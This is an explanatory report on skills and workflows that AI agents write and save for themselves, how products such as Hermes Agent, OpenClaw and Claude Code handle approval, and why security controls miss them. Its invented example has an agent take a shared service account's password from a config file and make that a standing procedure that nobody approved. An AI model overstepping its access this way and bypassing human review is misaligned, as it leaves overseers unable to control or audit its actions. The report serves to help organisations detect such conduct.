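# Unauthorised skills and workflows that AI agents write for themselves, and how organisations can detect them

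## What are self-written skills and workflows?

A self-written skill is a procedure that an AI agent writes and saves for its own reuse, usually based on a task it has just finished. A self-written workflow is a script or fixed sequence of steps created in the same way. Both outlast the conversation in which the agent wrote them, so an organisation can come to depend on procedures that none of its staff wrote and, in some cases, none has read. The best-known early example dates from 2023, and since late 2025 a shared file format has let many commercial agents load such procedures.

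### Agents, harnesses and permissions

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. A tool here is any operation the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a shell command. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, count a model as an agent when it can inspect files and tool results, choose an action, check the result and continue until it meets a stopping condition. They exclude a model that is called once and returns text.

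The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, files, standing instructions and permissions. For example, the harness in OpenAI's development kit for agents includes skills, a file of custom instructions, a shell tool for running code, a tool for editing files, and connections to outside tools through a shared protocol called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). Chen and colleagues also count the skill library as part of the harness, and they point out that the agent itself can edit the harness. A skill is mostly text in a folder, so an agent that can create and edit files there has the technical means to write one, though products differ in whether and when they let it.

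The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation, the tool results and any files it has opened. When the conversation ends, the model loses access to that text unless the agent or the harness has saved some of it. This is the practical reason for skills. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent gains no lasting advantage from completing a task, because what it worked out stays in a discarded transcript and it must work out the same routine again next time.

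An agent's permissions come in two layers. The harness controls which tools the agent may call and when it must first ask a person. Each database or file store also has its own rules on what a given account can open. An agent can often access more than anyone intended it to use.

### An invented example

Imagine a company whose accounts department uses an agent to reconcile invoices, that is, to match each supplier's invoice to an order and to a payment in the ledger. (The company, the agent and the skill are all invented.) The agent has an account of its own. One month the ledger times out halfway through the job. The agent looks for another route and finds, in a configuration file it can read, the password of a shared service account, which is an account that belongs to automated programs and not to any one person. It connects with that account, finishes the reconciliation and saves its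 method as a skill. Nobody asked for the skill and nobody has read it. The file might look like this:

```
reconcile-invoices/SKILL.md

---
name: reconcile-invoices
description: Matches supplier invoices to orders and ledger
  payments. Use for month-end reconciliation or when the user
  mentions unmatched invoices.
---

1. Export the month's open invoices.
2. Match each invoice to its order number and its payment.
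3. If the ledger times out, reconnect with the shared service
   account in config/batch.env and repeat the query.
4. List the unmatched invoices for the accounts team.
```

Most of this is useful, and an employee might have written much the same thing. But Step 3 turns a one-time improvisation into a regular practice.

### The parts of a skill file

The layout follows the common format defined in Agent Skills' *Specification*. A skill is a folder that contains at least a SKILL.md file. This file starts with a header that must include a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The instructions follow the header and can take any form. The folder may also contain scripts that the agent can run, reference documents, and assets such as templates or data files.

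The header can also include a licence, a compatibility note, a free-form "metadata" field and an experimental list of "allowed tools", which are approved in advance while the agent uses the skill. Only some agents honour this list. An agent that does can approve tools for itself by listing them in a skill it writes.

The format has no required field for an author, a source task or an approver. One sample in Agent Skills lists an author and a version number under "metadata", but both are optional. The format's checking tool tests only the header and the naming rules, so the invoice skill above would pass.

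An agent reads a skill in stages, as the task requires, an arrangement usually called progressive disclosure. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which introduced the format, describes the sequence for a skill that handles PDF files. When a conversation begins, the context window holds the general instructions, the name and description of every installed skill, and the user's message. Claude, Anthropic's model, judges from the description that the PDF skill is relevant and runs a shell command to read its SKILL.md. That file mentions a second one about filling in forms, which Claude opens because the task involves a form. Claude then begins the work.

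Agents start with only the name and description of each skill because every token (a word or piece of a word) in the context window costs money and takes up room. Agent Skills puts a name and description at about 100 tokens and recommends fewer than 5,000 for the full instructions. An agent with fifty skills therefore starts with about 5,000 tokens of names and descriptions, while the complete files could come to 250,000.

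So the description matters a great deal. In *16 posts tagged “skills”*, the programmer Simon Willison reproduces the instructions that OpenAI gives its coding agent Codex, which make the description the "primary trigger signal" for deciding whether a skill applies. In the invoice example, the description is accurate but gives no hint of the shared account. An agent sees step 3 only after it has loaded the skill, and a manager who scrolls through a list of names and descriptions doesn't see it at all.

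A skill can also include scripts, which Anthropic says Claude can run without first reading them into its context. This saves tokens and gives the same result each time. If the accounts agent had put the reconnection steps into a script, it could reconnect through the shared account every month without the relevant lines entering its context.

### Workflows, memory notes, plugins and model weights

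Researchers define a skill in slightly different ways. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as S = (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R is the set of supporting resources (which may be nearly empty) and C is the set of conditions under which the skill applies. In the invoice example, M is the four numbered steps, C is the description, and R is empty. Badhe and colleagues use a six-part formula but give a simpler test for what counts as a skill. It must be a separate package that people can revise without retraining the model, the agent must load it only when the situation calls for it, and it must contain a way of doing something rather than a fact or a log of events.

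A workflow leaves the model less discretion than a skill does, because its steps have a fixed order. In Badhe and colleagues' comparison, a scheduler starts it. They conclude that people can verify a workflow before use, but can verify a skill only in part. This seems right, since the model decides while it is working when a skill applies and how to interpret its instructions. The distinction is not firm, however. The same survey counts a saved sequence of actions as a skill once an agent retrieves it on demand, and some researchers use "workflow" for what is really a written recipe. For an organisation that wants to know what its agents can do, the label matters less than whether the file persists and can direct a later task.

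A memory note records an event or a fact, for instance that the ledger timed out on the 31st. Unlike a skill, it gives no procedure, but one more clause can remove that difference. If the note adds "and the batch account worked", an agent that reads it may well do exactly what step 3 prescribes.

Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, describes an open specification for packaging skills, settings for MCP connections, or both as a plugin, which is a folder with a small manifest. A colleague can then install the whole set in a different product. The specification leaves permissions, approval and checking the publisher's identity to each product.

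A skill is stored in a file and does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers inside the model that training sets. Anyone with access to the folder can open, edit or delete the file, which nobody can do with a habit that training has put into the weights. A company can also replace its model with a newer one, and the new model can load "reconcile-invoices" from the same library.

### From Minecraft to a shared file format

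Agents were saving their own procedures well before the SKILL.md format existed. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that played the video game Minecraft and kept a growing library of skills written as code. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed a task, wrote a program for it, ran the program in the game and revised it using error messages and feedback. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, the agent saved the program to the library with a searchable description. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moved on to another task. For each new task, it retrieved the five most relevant programs and could build on them. No person approved any of the programs, and GPT-4's weights did not change.

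Wang and colleagues tested the library by putting the agent into a new Minecraft world with an empty inventory and giving it four tasks it had not seen. With the library, the agent succeeded in all three attempts at every task, after 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without it, the agent needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed one attempt. They then gave the same library to AutoGPT, a different agent that had solved none of the four tasks alone, and it solved three of them at least once. Three attempts per task is a small sample, but the result is an early sign that a library written by one agent can extend what another agent can do.

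*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to websites. Its agent worked through a stream of web tasks, and a language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded before the agent moved on to the next. The agent extracted reusable routines from the successful attempts, replaced details such as "dry cat food" with general placeholders, and added the routines to its memory for later tasks. It used one early routine, "find a place by its name", to build a longer one, "get the zip code of a place". On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, the method raised the success rate from 23.5% to 35.5% with a 2023 GPT-4 model. A rival system with 14 workflows from human experts reached 33.0%.

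Both projects kept procedures that worked. The critic in Voyager and the judge in Agent Workflow Memory checked whether the agent had completed the task, but neither was responsible for checking whether it was allowed to use the means it had used. Permission is rarely an issue in Minecraft, but it matters in an accounts department. The invoice agent completed its reconciliation, and its skill could have passed such a check with step 3 in place.

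Anthropic introduced the file format for skills on 16 October 2025 and published it as an open standard on 18 December. Willison found the specification tiny and "quite heavily under-specified". Earlier that month, he had noticed OpenAI adopting skills in ChatGPT and Codex. By February 2026, developers could also use them through OpenAI's programming interface. Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* lists more than thirty products that support the format, including Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini CLI. On 22 October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), an industry body for open agent standards, announced that Anthropic had contributed the format to it.

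In its launch post for skills, Anthropic advised users to ask Claude to capture its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill. It also hoped to eventually let agents create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

### Who wrote it, and who read it

The skills in an organisation's library can come from three places. Staff write some of them, as they would write a manual. Others come from outside the organisation. Zhou and colleagues put the largest public platform they list, SkillsMP, at more than 700,000 skills. The rest are self-written, meaning that an agent distilled them from its own past runs, composed them for the task at hand or extracted them from documents.

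These origins are much harder to tell apart in a folder than in principle, because all three kinds of skill use the same format, in which naming the author is optional. A skill can also have more than one origin. Under the Codex instructions that Willison reproduces, the agent should prefer "running or patching" the scripts in a skill to retyping large blocks of code, so a skill that an engineer wrote in March may contain an agent's changes by June. When someone uploads a self-written skill to a public platform, it becomes a downloaded skill for the next company that installs it.

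Among self-written skills, a good deal turns on what people did before and after the agent saved the file. Suppose the accounts manager says "save that as a skill", opens the file, strikes out step 3 and approves the rest. The skill is then requested and approved. Suppose instead that she makes the same request and never opens the file. She has a skill that she asked for, containing a step that she does not know about, and her request covers the step only if asking for a result means accepting every means to it. In the example as first told, the agent saved the skill unasked and nobody looked at it, so that no one in the department may even know it exists. (An agent may also save a skill unasked and show it to someone who then approves it. For most purposes that belongs with the first case.)

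Chen and colleagues similarly sort self-improving systems by who validates each change. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human "on the loop", an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Under this scheme, the manager who requests a skill and never opens it has left the loop closed, just as if she had not asked for it. Checking the reconciled invoices every month does little to help, because the totals are the same whichever account the agent used to get them.

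## How do today's agents write, save and reuse them?

Agents add self-written skills to a library through a repeating cycle. An agent carries out some tasks, the harness records what happened, and an update method turns that record into new or revised skills for later tasks. Products differ mainly in what starts the cycle and whether a person must approve changes to the library. Hermes Agent requires no approval by default. OpenClaw adopted the same default during 2026 and has since been reworking it. In Claude Code, whether approval is required depends on the session's permission mode.

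### The update loop

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, write the cycle as one formula:

```
L(t+1) = E(L(t), Q(t), T(t))
```

L(t) is the skill library at step t, meaning every skill the agent could load at that point. Q(t) is the batch of tasks the agent works through next. T(t) is the set of traces from those tasks, including tool calls, results and errors. E is the update method, which consists of the code, prompts and usually a language model that together determine what to add, change or remove in the library. L(t+1) is the library the agent will use for the next batch of tasks.

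In the invoice example, Q(t) is the month-end reconciliation. T(t) contains the timeout, the configuration file, the password and the query that finally worked. E condenses this into four numbered steps, and L(t+1) is the old library plus "reconcile-invoices". When someone asks for the next reconciliation a month later, the agent recognises the skill's description and loads the file. It then has step 3 in its context before the ledger can time out, but it doesn't see the trace from the first month.

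Mao and colleagues ran the update method after every three tasks. A full episode had 21 tasks and six updates, so the last three tasks used the finished library. Between tasks they cleared the files, running processes and chat history, so that only the library carried over. In ordinary use, memory notes and leftover files usually survive too.

In the formula, E includes the choice of which skills to keep. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, separates this choice from the step before it. The system first proposes a candidate skill or an edit, and an admission rule then determines whether it enters the library. The rule can be a unit test or a trial run for a skill written as code, but for one written as prose the system often has to rely on a judge model's assessment or on whether later tasks succeed. One system in the survey admits changes provisionally and reverses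 them if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. A system can also have no admission rule, in which case the library accumulates whatever the agent proposes.

Li's version of the formula explicitly includes the trigger for an update, which can be a timer, the end of a task, a failure or a user's edit. The system then needs a signal to learn from, such as a reward, a written criticism or the model's own judgement. Li also lists ten kinds of change to a library, including adding, refining, merging, splitting, rewriting and removing skills. So the same loop that creates "reconcile-invoices" can alter a skill that a member of staff wrote.

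Neither version includes a term for a person's approval. If a product requires approval, that requirement is a condition in the admission rule. The rest of the loop runs the same way if someone turns it off.

A saved skill has no effect until an agent loads and follows it in a later task. Mao and colleagues therefore record the writing, retrieval and execution of skills separately. A skill for a quarterly procedure could stay in a library for three months before anyone had a chance to notice what it does.

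### What makes Hermes Agent save a skill

Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, can run this whole loop without a person. People install it on their own computers or servers and talk to it from a command line or through services such as Slack and Telegram. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent's standing instructions are to record any non-trivial workflow for future use. In practice, this covers cases where the agent has worked out a multi-step workflow worth repeating, where it has hit errors and found a way past them, as the invoice agent did with the ledger, or where the user has corrected its approach.

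The model judges when one of these applies. *Hermes Learning Loop*, a third-party guide that its publisher, Use Apify, checked against the official documentation on 9 September 2026, reports no confidence score or similarity threshold that an administrator could raise. An earlier edition gave a threshold of 0.7, which Use Apify has withdrawn. The guide adds that a correction such as "no, use the staging endpoint" is more likely to produce a skill than ten clean runs of the same task, but it gives no measurements to support this.

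The agent can save a skill during a conversation. Afterwards, a second copy of the agent can review what has just happened and write a memory note, a skill or neither. This background review is on by default, and the user sees a short notice that memory has changed. Users can also ask for a skill with the command `/learn`, using a folder, a web page or the conversation they have just had as the source.

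All these routes use a tool called `skill_manage`, which lets the agent create or delete a skill, patch a passage or replace the whole SKILL.md file, and add or remove supporting files such as scripts. An automatic checker warns the agent about skills that are too long or badly organised, but it never blocks a write.

Nous Research also has a house style for skills, which should record lessons rather than logs. The agent writes each pitfall as a general rule with one clause of explanation, and leaves out dates, quoted chat and the story of the incident. This keeps the files short and reusable, but it also removes what a reviewer of the invoice skill would most want to know, which is that the agent first tried the shared service account on its own initiative. The reviewer sees only a rule about reconnecting with that account.

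The `skills.write_approval` setting controls whether a person must approve the agent's skill changes. In the documentation of October 2026 its default is false, so the agent writes skills freely, including from the background review. When an administrator sets it to true, Hermes holds every `skill_manage` write, whether it adds, edits or deletes, until someone approves or rejects it. A reviewer can list the waiting changes with a one-line summary of each, compare the old and new text in full, and approve them singly or all at once. Chat apps cut long comparisons short, so a reviewer working from Slack has to open a long skill elsewhere to read all of it. The setting applies only to `skill_manage`, so an agent that also has a shell may be able to change the same text files with an ordinary command.

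Hermes has a separate scanner that looks for dangerous patterns in agent-written skills. Use Apify reports that this scanner is also off by default. The default settings are stricter for skills from public registries. Hermes scans each one before installation and refuses any that the scanner rates as dangerous, even if the user tries to force the installation.

### Which skills Hermes can rewrite

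Hermes normally writes new skills to the user's skill folder. An administrator can use the `skills.create_dir` setting to send them elsewhere, such as to a shared volume that a fleet of agents reads. Hermes edits existing skills wherever it finds them, so it can change a team's skills in a shared folder if its process can write there. Nous Research warns that listing a folder as external does not protect it, and recommends file permissions for skills that must stay read-only.

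The background review has the widest reach. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, it can patch or rewrite any skill it learns from, whether a person wrote it, a registry supplied it or Nous Research shipped it with the product. This is meant to put each lesson into the skill that governs the task. A user can "pin" a skill, but according to the detailed account of that feature, pinning prevents only deletion and still allows edits.

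Suppose the accounts team had written "reconcile-invoices" itself, without a reconnection step, and kept it in a shared folder. After the night of the timeout, the review could add step 3 to the team's file. Every agent that reads the folder could then load the new version the following month, while the staff still thought of the skill as their own.

After an edit to a registry or bundled skill, Hermes treats the skill as locally modified, and its update command stops overwriting it. The skill then misses the publisher's later corrections, including any security fixes, unless someone forces the update.

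Hermes also has a maintenance routine, the curator, which deals with clutter. Each solved problem can leave another narrow skill behind, and Li reports that agents get worse at picking the right skill once an unsorted library reaches somewhere between tens and hundreds of entries. The curator runs about once a week, after the agent has been idle for two hours. It marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30, though Nous Research gives 30 and 90 days elsewhere on the same page. Users can restore archived skills. A second stage, off by default, uses a model to merge overlapping skills into broader ones.

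By default, the curator archives only skills that the background review created or that a user hands over to it. It doesn't archive skills the agent saved during a conversation, because Nous Research assumes the user wanted them. But the agent's standing instructions can also lead it to save a skill mid-conversation without being asked, and Hermes then groups that skill with the ones the user requested. Under the default settings, such a skill needs no approval when it is saved and never expires.

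### OpenClaw's changing defaults

OpenClaw, a personal agent that also writes its own skills, has changed its rules for doing so several times within a year. OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* described the feature as experimental and off by default. It advised users to allow automatic writing only in trusted workspaces, and only after reviewing the plugin's proposals.

The next design added a proposal stage before a skill entered the library. The agent first wrote a draft, which OpenClaw explained at launch was named PROPOSAL.md, not SKILL.md, so the agent did not run it. By default, OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* showed a person an approval prompt before the agent could apply, reject or quarantine a draft. The tool worked only on skills in the agent's workspace, not on those that came with the product or from the public hub, so it had a narrower reach than its counterpart in Hermes.

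In a later version of OpenClaw, the agent no longer had to ask before applying its own proposals, although OpenClaw specified that a skill the user had requested through the `/learn` command still waited for someone to apply it. By September 2026, OpenClaw listed "auto" as the default for two settings. With this default, `autonomous.mode` let the agent write and maintain skills directly after each turn and in a weekly pass, and `approvalPolicy` removed the extra prompt when the agent decided to apply a proposal.

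An organisation could still set its own rule for accepting proposals. OpenClaw let outside evaluators examine a proposal, and a "block" verdict stopped the agent from applying it. But only a completed verdict could stop a proposal. If the evaluator crashed, OpenClaw recorded the failure and the proposal could go ahead. A company that uses the evaluator as a safety check would need a crash to block the proposal instead.

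ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, which appears to be an unofficial guide, lists the most recent changes by release. Learning is on by default in 2026.10.4. The 2026.10.10 beta removes the "propose" mode and the approval setting. If a user upgrades and runs OpenClaw's repair command, the command changes "propose" to "off" and archives any waiting drafts without installing them. Agents would therefore stop learning at a company that had chosen "propose" so that its staff could review each skill.

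OpenClaw's newest documentation nevertheless describes drafts that wait for a person to choose Apply or Discard, alongside a separate auto mode. Each agent can have up to 50 drafts waiting, and at that limit the reviews save nothing new. When someone applies a draft, OpenClaw keeps the previous version of the skill so the user can undo the change. These drafts may replace the older proposals, but the two accounts don't fully agree. A company that relies on approval in OpenClaw should test what its installed release does.

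### Claude Code's workflows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write a skill when a user asks for one, as Anthropic suggested when it launched the format. It can also write a workflow, which Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* defines as a JavaScript script that directs many subagents, separate agents that each take on one part of the job. In Anthropic's sample script, one subagent lists the source files that handle web requests, each file then gets its own subagent to look for missing login checks, and the script collects the answers.

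The script holds the plan and the intermediate results, and Claude's context receives only the final answer. The script cannot open files or run commands itself, so it sends instructions to subagents that have the tools to do so. By default, up to 16 subagents can work at once, with a ceiling of 1,000 in one run.

A user can ask for a workflow in plain words or by typing the keyword "ultracode". Since version 2.1.210, the keyword works only in a prompt that a person types. Before that, it also worked in an automated message or a comment on a code change that reached the conversation. A user can also turn on a setting with the same name, which lets Claude decide which tasks warrant a workflow. Claude may write several in a row for one request, such as one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change. The setting lasts for one session unless the user makes it permanent.

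Before a run, Claude Code can show an approval prompt with the planned phases. The user can start the run, cancel it or read the script first. How often the prompt appears depends on the permission mode, and Anthropic's documentation of October 2026 gives these rules:

| Permission mode | When Claude Code asks before a workflow starts |
|---|---|
| Manual, or "accept edits" | Before every run, unless the user has chosen "don't ask again" for that named workflow in that project |
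| Auto | At the first launch only, and not at all with the ultracode setting on |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Non-interactive runs and programs built on Anthropic's Agent SDK | Never, though the session's permission rules can still refuse the launch |

In manual mode, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only for a workflow that already has a name, such as a saved one. It always asks before running a script that Claude has just written for the current task. In auto mode, Claude Code records a single "yes" in the user's settings and starts later workflows without asking, including those whose scripts Claude had not yet written when the user agreed.

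This matters because Anthropic has made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. In that mode, a classifier reviews many actions in place of the user. In support of the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they approve most requests without much thought. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, where no workflow prompt appears. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the low rejection rate could also mean that most requests were harmless. But the workflow prompt lists planned phases, so it resembles a plan more than a single permission request. If users treat it as they treat plans, auto mode removes a prompt that they would often have rejected.

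Even after the script is approved, the subagents' tool calls go through the same permission checks and sandboxing as any others in the session. In auto mode, the classifier also doesn't treat the instructions a script passes to a subagent as user requests.

To save a workflow in Claude Code, a user opens the list of runs, selects one and presses "s". The script then becomes a command that anyone with access to it can run by name. The user can save it for personal use or in the project, where everyone who copies the code repository gets it too. Even if the user doesn't save the workflow, Claude Code writes the script of every run to a file in the session's folder, and the user can edit that file and ask Claude to run it again.

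Claude can edit a saved workflow when a user asks. The "don't ask again" choice applies to the workflow's name and project, and Anthropic doesn't mention asking the user again after the script changes. A user who approved "audit-routes" once may later run a substantially different script under the same approval.

Administrators can switch workflows off for a whole organisation with the managed setting `disableWorkflows` or a toggle on the administration page. This also removes ultracode, although a run already in progress continues. Administrators can't forbid ultracode alone, so a company that wants its developers to have workflows on request, but doesn't want Claude to decide when to write them, has to rely on the developers to leave ultracode off.

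### The products compared

OpenAI's Codex can also change a skill while using it, by patching the skill's scripts. Mao and colleagues tested Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw with outside methods for updating skills. Hermes was the only agent they also tested with its built-in method, so the results for the other three don't show how those products write skills as supplied to customers.

| Product | What triggers writing | Is approval the default? | Who can reuse the result? | Can the agent edit it later? | Date of the settings |
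|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent, in conversation | A workflow worth repeating, a solved error, a correction, or `/learn` | No | The same user profile, or every agent that reads a shared folder | Yes | October 2026 |
| Hermes Agent, background review | An automatic review after the conversation has moved on | No | As above | Yes, and it can edit skills by staff or outside publishers | October 2026 |
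| OpenClaw | A user's request, or automatic learning | No in the September documentation; the October beta removes the approval setting | One agent, since release 2026.9.3 | Yes | Releases 2026.9.3 to 2026.10.10 beta |
| Claude Code workflow, on request | A user's request or the keyword | In manual mode, before every run; in auto mode, once | The user, or everyone with the repository once a person saves it there | Yes, when a user asks | October 2026 |
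| Claude Code workflow, ultracode setting on | Claude's judgement that a task warrants one | In manual mode, yes; in auto mode, no | As above | As above | October 2026 |

The products also differ in which procedure runs when two have the same name. In Claude Code, a workflow saved in the project takes precedence over a personal one. In Hermes, a skill in the user's own folder takes precedence over one in an external team folder. Hermes hides the team's skill and logs a warning. If the accounts team already had a "reconcile-invoices" skill in the shared folder and the invoice agent saved its own under the same name, the agent would load its own version from then on, even though the team's approved file had not changed.

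## Why do an organisation's usual controls miss them?

Most security controls act on a particular event, such as an installation, a login or a request for data. Saving a skill looks routine because an approved agent is using its existing account to write a text file in a folder it already has permission to write to. Every control can therefore work correctly without the organisation learning that its agent has a new standing procedure.

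### Approval at deployment

Before an agent goes into use, a careful company reviews its model, tools, account and intended job. In the invoice example, the reviewers would have had good reason to approve an agent that matches invoices through its own account, because step 3 did not exist yet.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, describe an agent at step t in a way that makes the gap easy to see:

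```
A(t) = (Θ(t), M(t), T(t), W(t))
```

Θ is the model, including its weights. M is the agent's memory and context, T is its tools and skills, and W is its workflows and the rules for passing work between agents. A deployment review examines A(0). A new model changes Θ and usually arrives as a numbered release, so a company can use it to trigger another review. But the agent itself can change M, T and W between releases. After a year, the company may still be running the model it approved, but with a skill library that no reviewer has seen.

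Later reviews may not close this gap. Cequence Security, which sells security products for agents, reports in *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) that only 34% of the organisations surveyed check an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action. Most rely on periodic reviews or on permissions that they set once and never revisit. In a periodic review, reviewers would find step 3 if they opened the skill library. But a review of access rights covers accounts, and saving the skill didn't change the rights of the invoice agent's own account.

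### Permission checks

A permission check determines whether an account may take a particular action at that moment. On the night of the timeout, the agent passed three of these checks. It could read `config/batch.env` because nobody had restricted that file. It could query the ledger with the batch account because that account has permission to do so. It could write to the skill folder because saving skills is a feature of the product. Together, these actions created a rule that the agent should use an account that belongs to something else whenever the ledger times out, and no system was responsible for judging that rule.

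Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from what they call activation authority, the right of a stored item to influence a later decision or action. A company may let an agent save a note without wanting later agents to treat it as an instruction. A skill folder doesn't keep these permissions separate, because the harness offers any file there to the agent for every task that fits the file's description. Permission to write the file is therefore in effect permission to give instructions.

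A skill also usually has no permissions of its own. In most deployments, every skill inherits whatever the agent can access, including tokens and database passwords, according to *5 Claude Agent Skills Risks Every CISO Should Know* (Borah, 2026), a post for the Cloud Security Alliance. The post is mainly about skills that people install, but a skill the agent wrote inherits access in the same way. The company therefore can't give the accounts agent broad access for one procedure and narrow access for "reconcile-invoices".

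### Software inventories and scanners

Companies keep inventories of the software on their machines, and the tools that compile them look for installed programs. These tools miss skills because a skill is a text file in a folder. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, gives this problem its own entry, AST09 or "No Governance", in its *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026).

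In its draft list of June 2026, OWASP describes organisations with no inventory of skills, approval process or audit trail, and no way to revoke a skill. Developers install skills with a one-line command that creates no entry in the company's asset database and has no connection to its identity system. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an "orphaned skill" stays active with a developer's credentials after the developer has left. OWASP rates the risk as medium, below malicious and over-privileged skills. Version 1.0 of the list followed on 17 August, according to Adversa AI, a security company whose researchers helped review it.

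OWASP wrote this entry with installed skills in mind, and self-written ones are harder to notice. Installing a skill involves a command, a download and a publisher, any of which a company could monitor. When the invoice agent saved its own skill, the only sign was a new file. Borah adds that Claude Code keeps skills in a folder on each developer's computer, with no central register and no event in the company's security log.

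Some agents don't run on company computers. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes agents that employees build inside project trackers and customer databases. These run on the supplier's platform, where security tools on company devices can't detect them. If such an agent saves procedures, a search of every company laptop would not find those procedures.

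Scanners that do open the file can miss harmful instructions written in plain language. OWASP gives the example of a scanner that can spot the download command `curl` in a script but not a sentence telling the agent to fetch a file and send it to an address. In a very small test by the security company Snyk, a pattern-matching scanner caught three of four malicious skills but missed the fourth, which used only plain language. Unlike those skills, the invoice skill was not meant to do harm. It contains no malicious command and no password, only the name of the file where the password is, so a scanner for leaked passwords would find nothing in it.

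A company can hash, sign and compare a skill's text file, although Adversa AI calls a skill "prose that executes" and argues that package security assumes code that people can check in these ways. To make the comparison, the company needs a trusted version of the file. For a downloaded skill, it can use the publisher's release. A skill that an agent wrote for itself, such as "reconcile-invoices", has no official release, so the company would first have to read the skill and decide which version it accepts.

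### Identity systems

Identity systems record which account did what, but many agents use somebody else's account. Markovic reports that, in data the security vendor Nudge Security collected from its customers, agents often worked through the access grant or key of the employee who set them up. The company's logs then show the employee's name. If a sales manager's agent writes itself a procedure and follows it every week, the logs make this look like a change in the manager's own habits.

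The practice is common. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 professionals from January 2026, which Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes, 31% said their organisations let agents operate under a person's identity and 43% used shared or generic service accounts. Only 36% gave agents dedicated identities. (Organisations often use more than one method, so the figures overlap.)

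Giving each agent its own account is sound advice, but it wouldn't have been enough here. The invoice agent had its own account, yet when it followed step 3 it connected as the batch program, so the ledger attributed the query to the batch program. Even if the agent hadn't switched, its account would have shown only which agent ran the query, not whether it was following its original instructions, a skill written by staff or one it had written itself.

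### Logs

Logs come closest to showing a self-written skill at work. The harness's log for the second month might look like this (it is invented, like the rest of the example):

```
09:02  read   reconcile-invoices/SKILL.md
09:03  query  ledger: open invoices            ok
09:14  query  ledger: payments                 timeout
09:15  read   config/batch.env                 ok
09:15  shell  connect to ledger, run query     ok
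```

An investigator who had this log and suspected the skill could work out what happened. But the log only lists events in order of time, and doesn't link the read at 09:15 to the skill that the agent loaded at 09:02. If the agent had loaded four skills that morning, the investigator couldn't tell from the log which one prompted the read, or whether the agent had improvised again. The first line also gives the file's name but not its contents, so if the agent has since rewritten the skill, the investigator will open a different text from the one the agent followed. Someone who starts from the ledger's own log has even less information, because it shows only a successful query by the batch account.

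A 2026 survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals suggests that most organisations would struggle even to list an agent's actions. Salt Labs, part of the security vendor Salt Security, ran the survey. According to Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), only 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace the full path from instruction through tools and programming interfaces to outcome for all their agents. When asked how long it would take to establish everything one agent did yesterday, 15.7% said minutes and 64.5% said hours or days of manual work. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 77% said their agents chain actions in sequences that no single team designed in advance.

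In the survey's best-known finding, 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected, within the past year, an agent action that the organisation "did not intend, expect, or authorize". Of that group, 53.9% reported an external call or transaction and 41.9% reported that an agent had changed or deleted data. These figures call for caution because Salt sells products that address the problem, and the question combines confirmed cases with suspected ones and unauthorised actions with merely unexpected ones. The survey also did not measure self-written skills, so it counted an agent following its own saved procedure in the same way as one that had misread a request or been manipulated by an attacker. The results therefore give some indication of how well organisations can trace their agents, but not of how often a self-written skill was the cause.

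Other surveys give very different numbers for traceability, depending on how the question is worded. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports that 84% of 1,100 decision-makers surveyed claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), based on 900 technology leaders, reports that one in eight can fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days ago. Gravitee sells agent management software, so it too benefits from a low number. None of these questions covered whether the organisation could tell which skill an agent had been following, which is harder still.

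### How a condition gets lost

A skill can cause the same trouble even when the agent had permission for the original action. Suppose instead that the accounts manager was watching when the ledger timed out. The books had to close at midnight, so she phoned the IT department, which agreed that the agent could use the batch account once because no other job needed it that evening. She told the agent to go ahead, and it then saved its method with step 3 worded exactly as before.

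| Circumstance that evening | Does step 3 include it? | What can happen later |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger had timed out | Yes | The agent applies the step only after a timeout, as intended |
| The manager gave the instruction | No | The agent does the same for a temporary clerk |
| IT agreed to a single use | No | The agent uses the account after every timeout |
| The books were about to close | No | The agent uses it on a quiet morning, when it could have waited |
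| No other job needed the account | No | The agent's query holds up the payroll run |
| The account could only read the ledger | No | IT later lets the account make payments, and the agent gains that power too |

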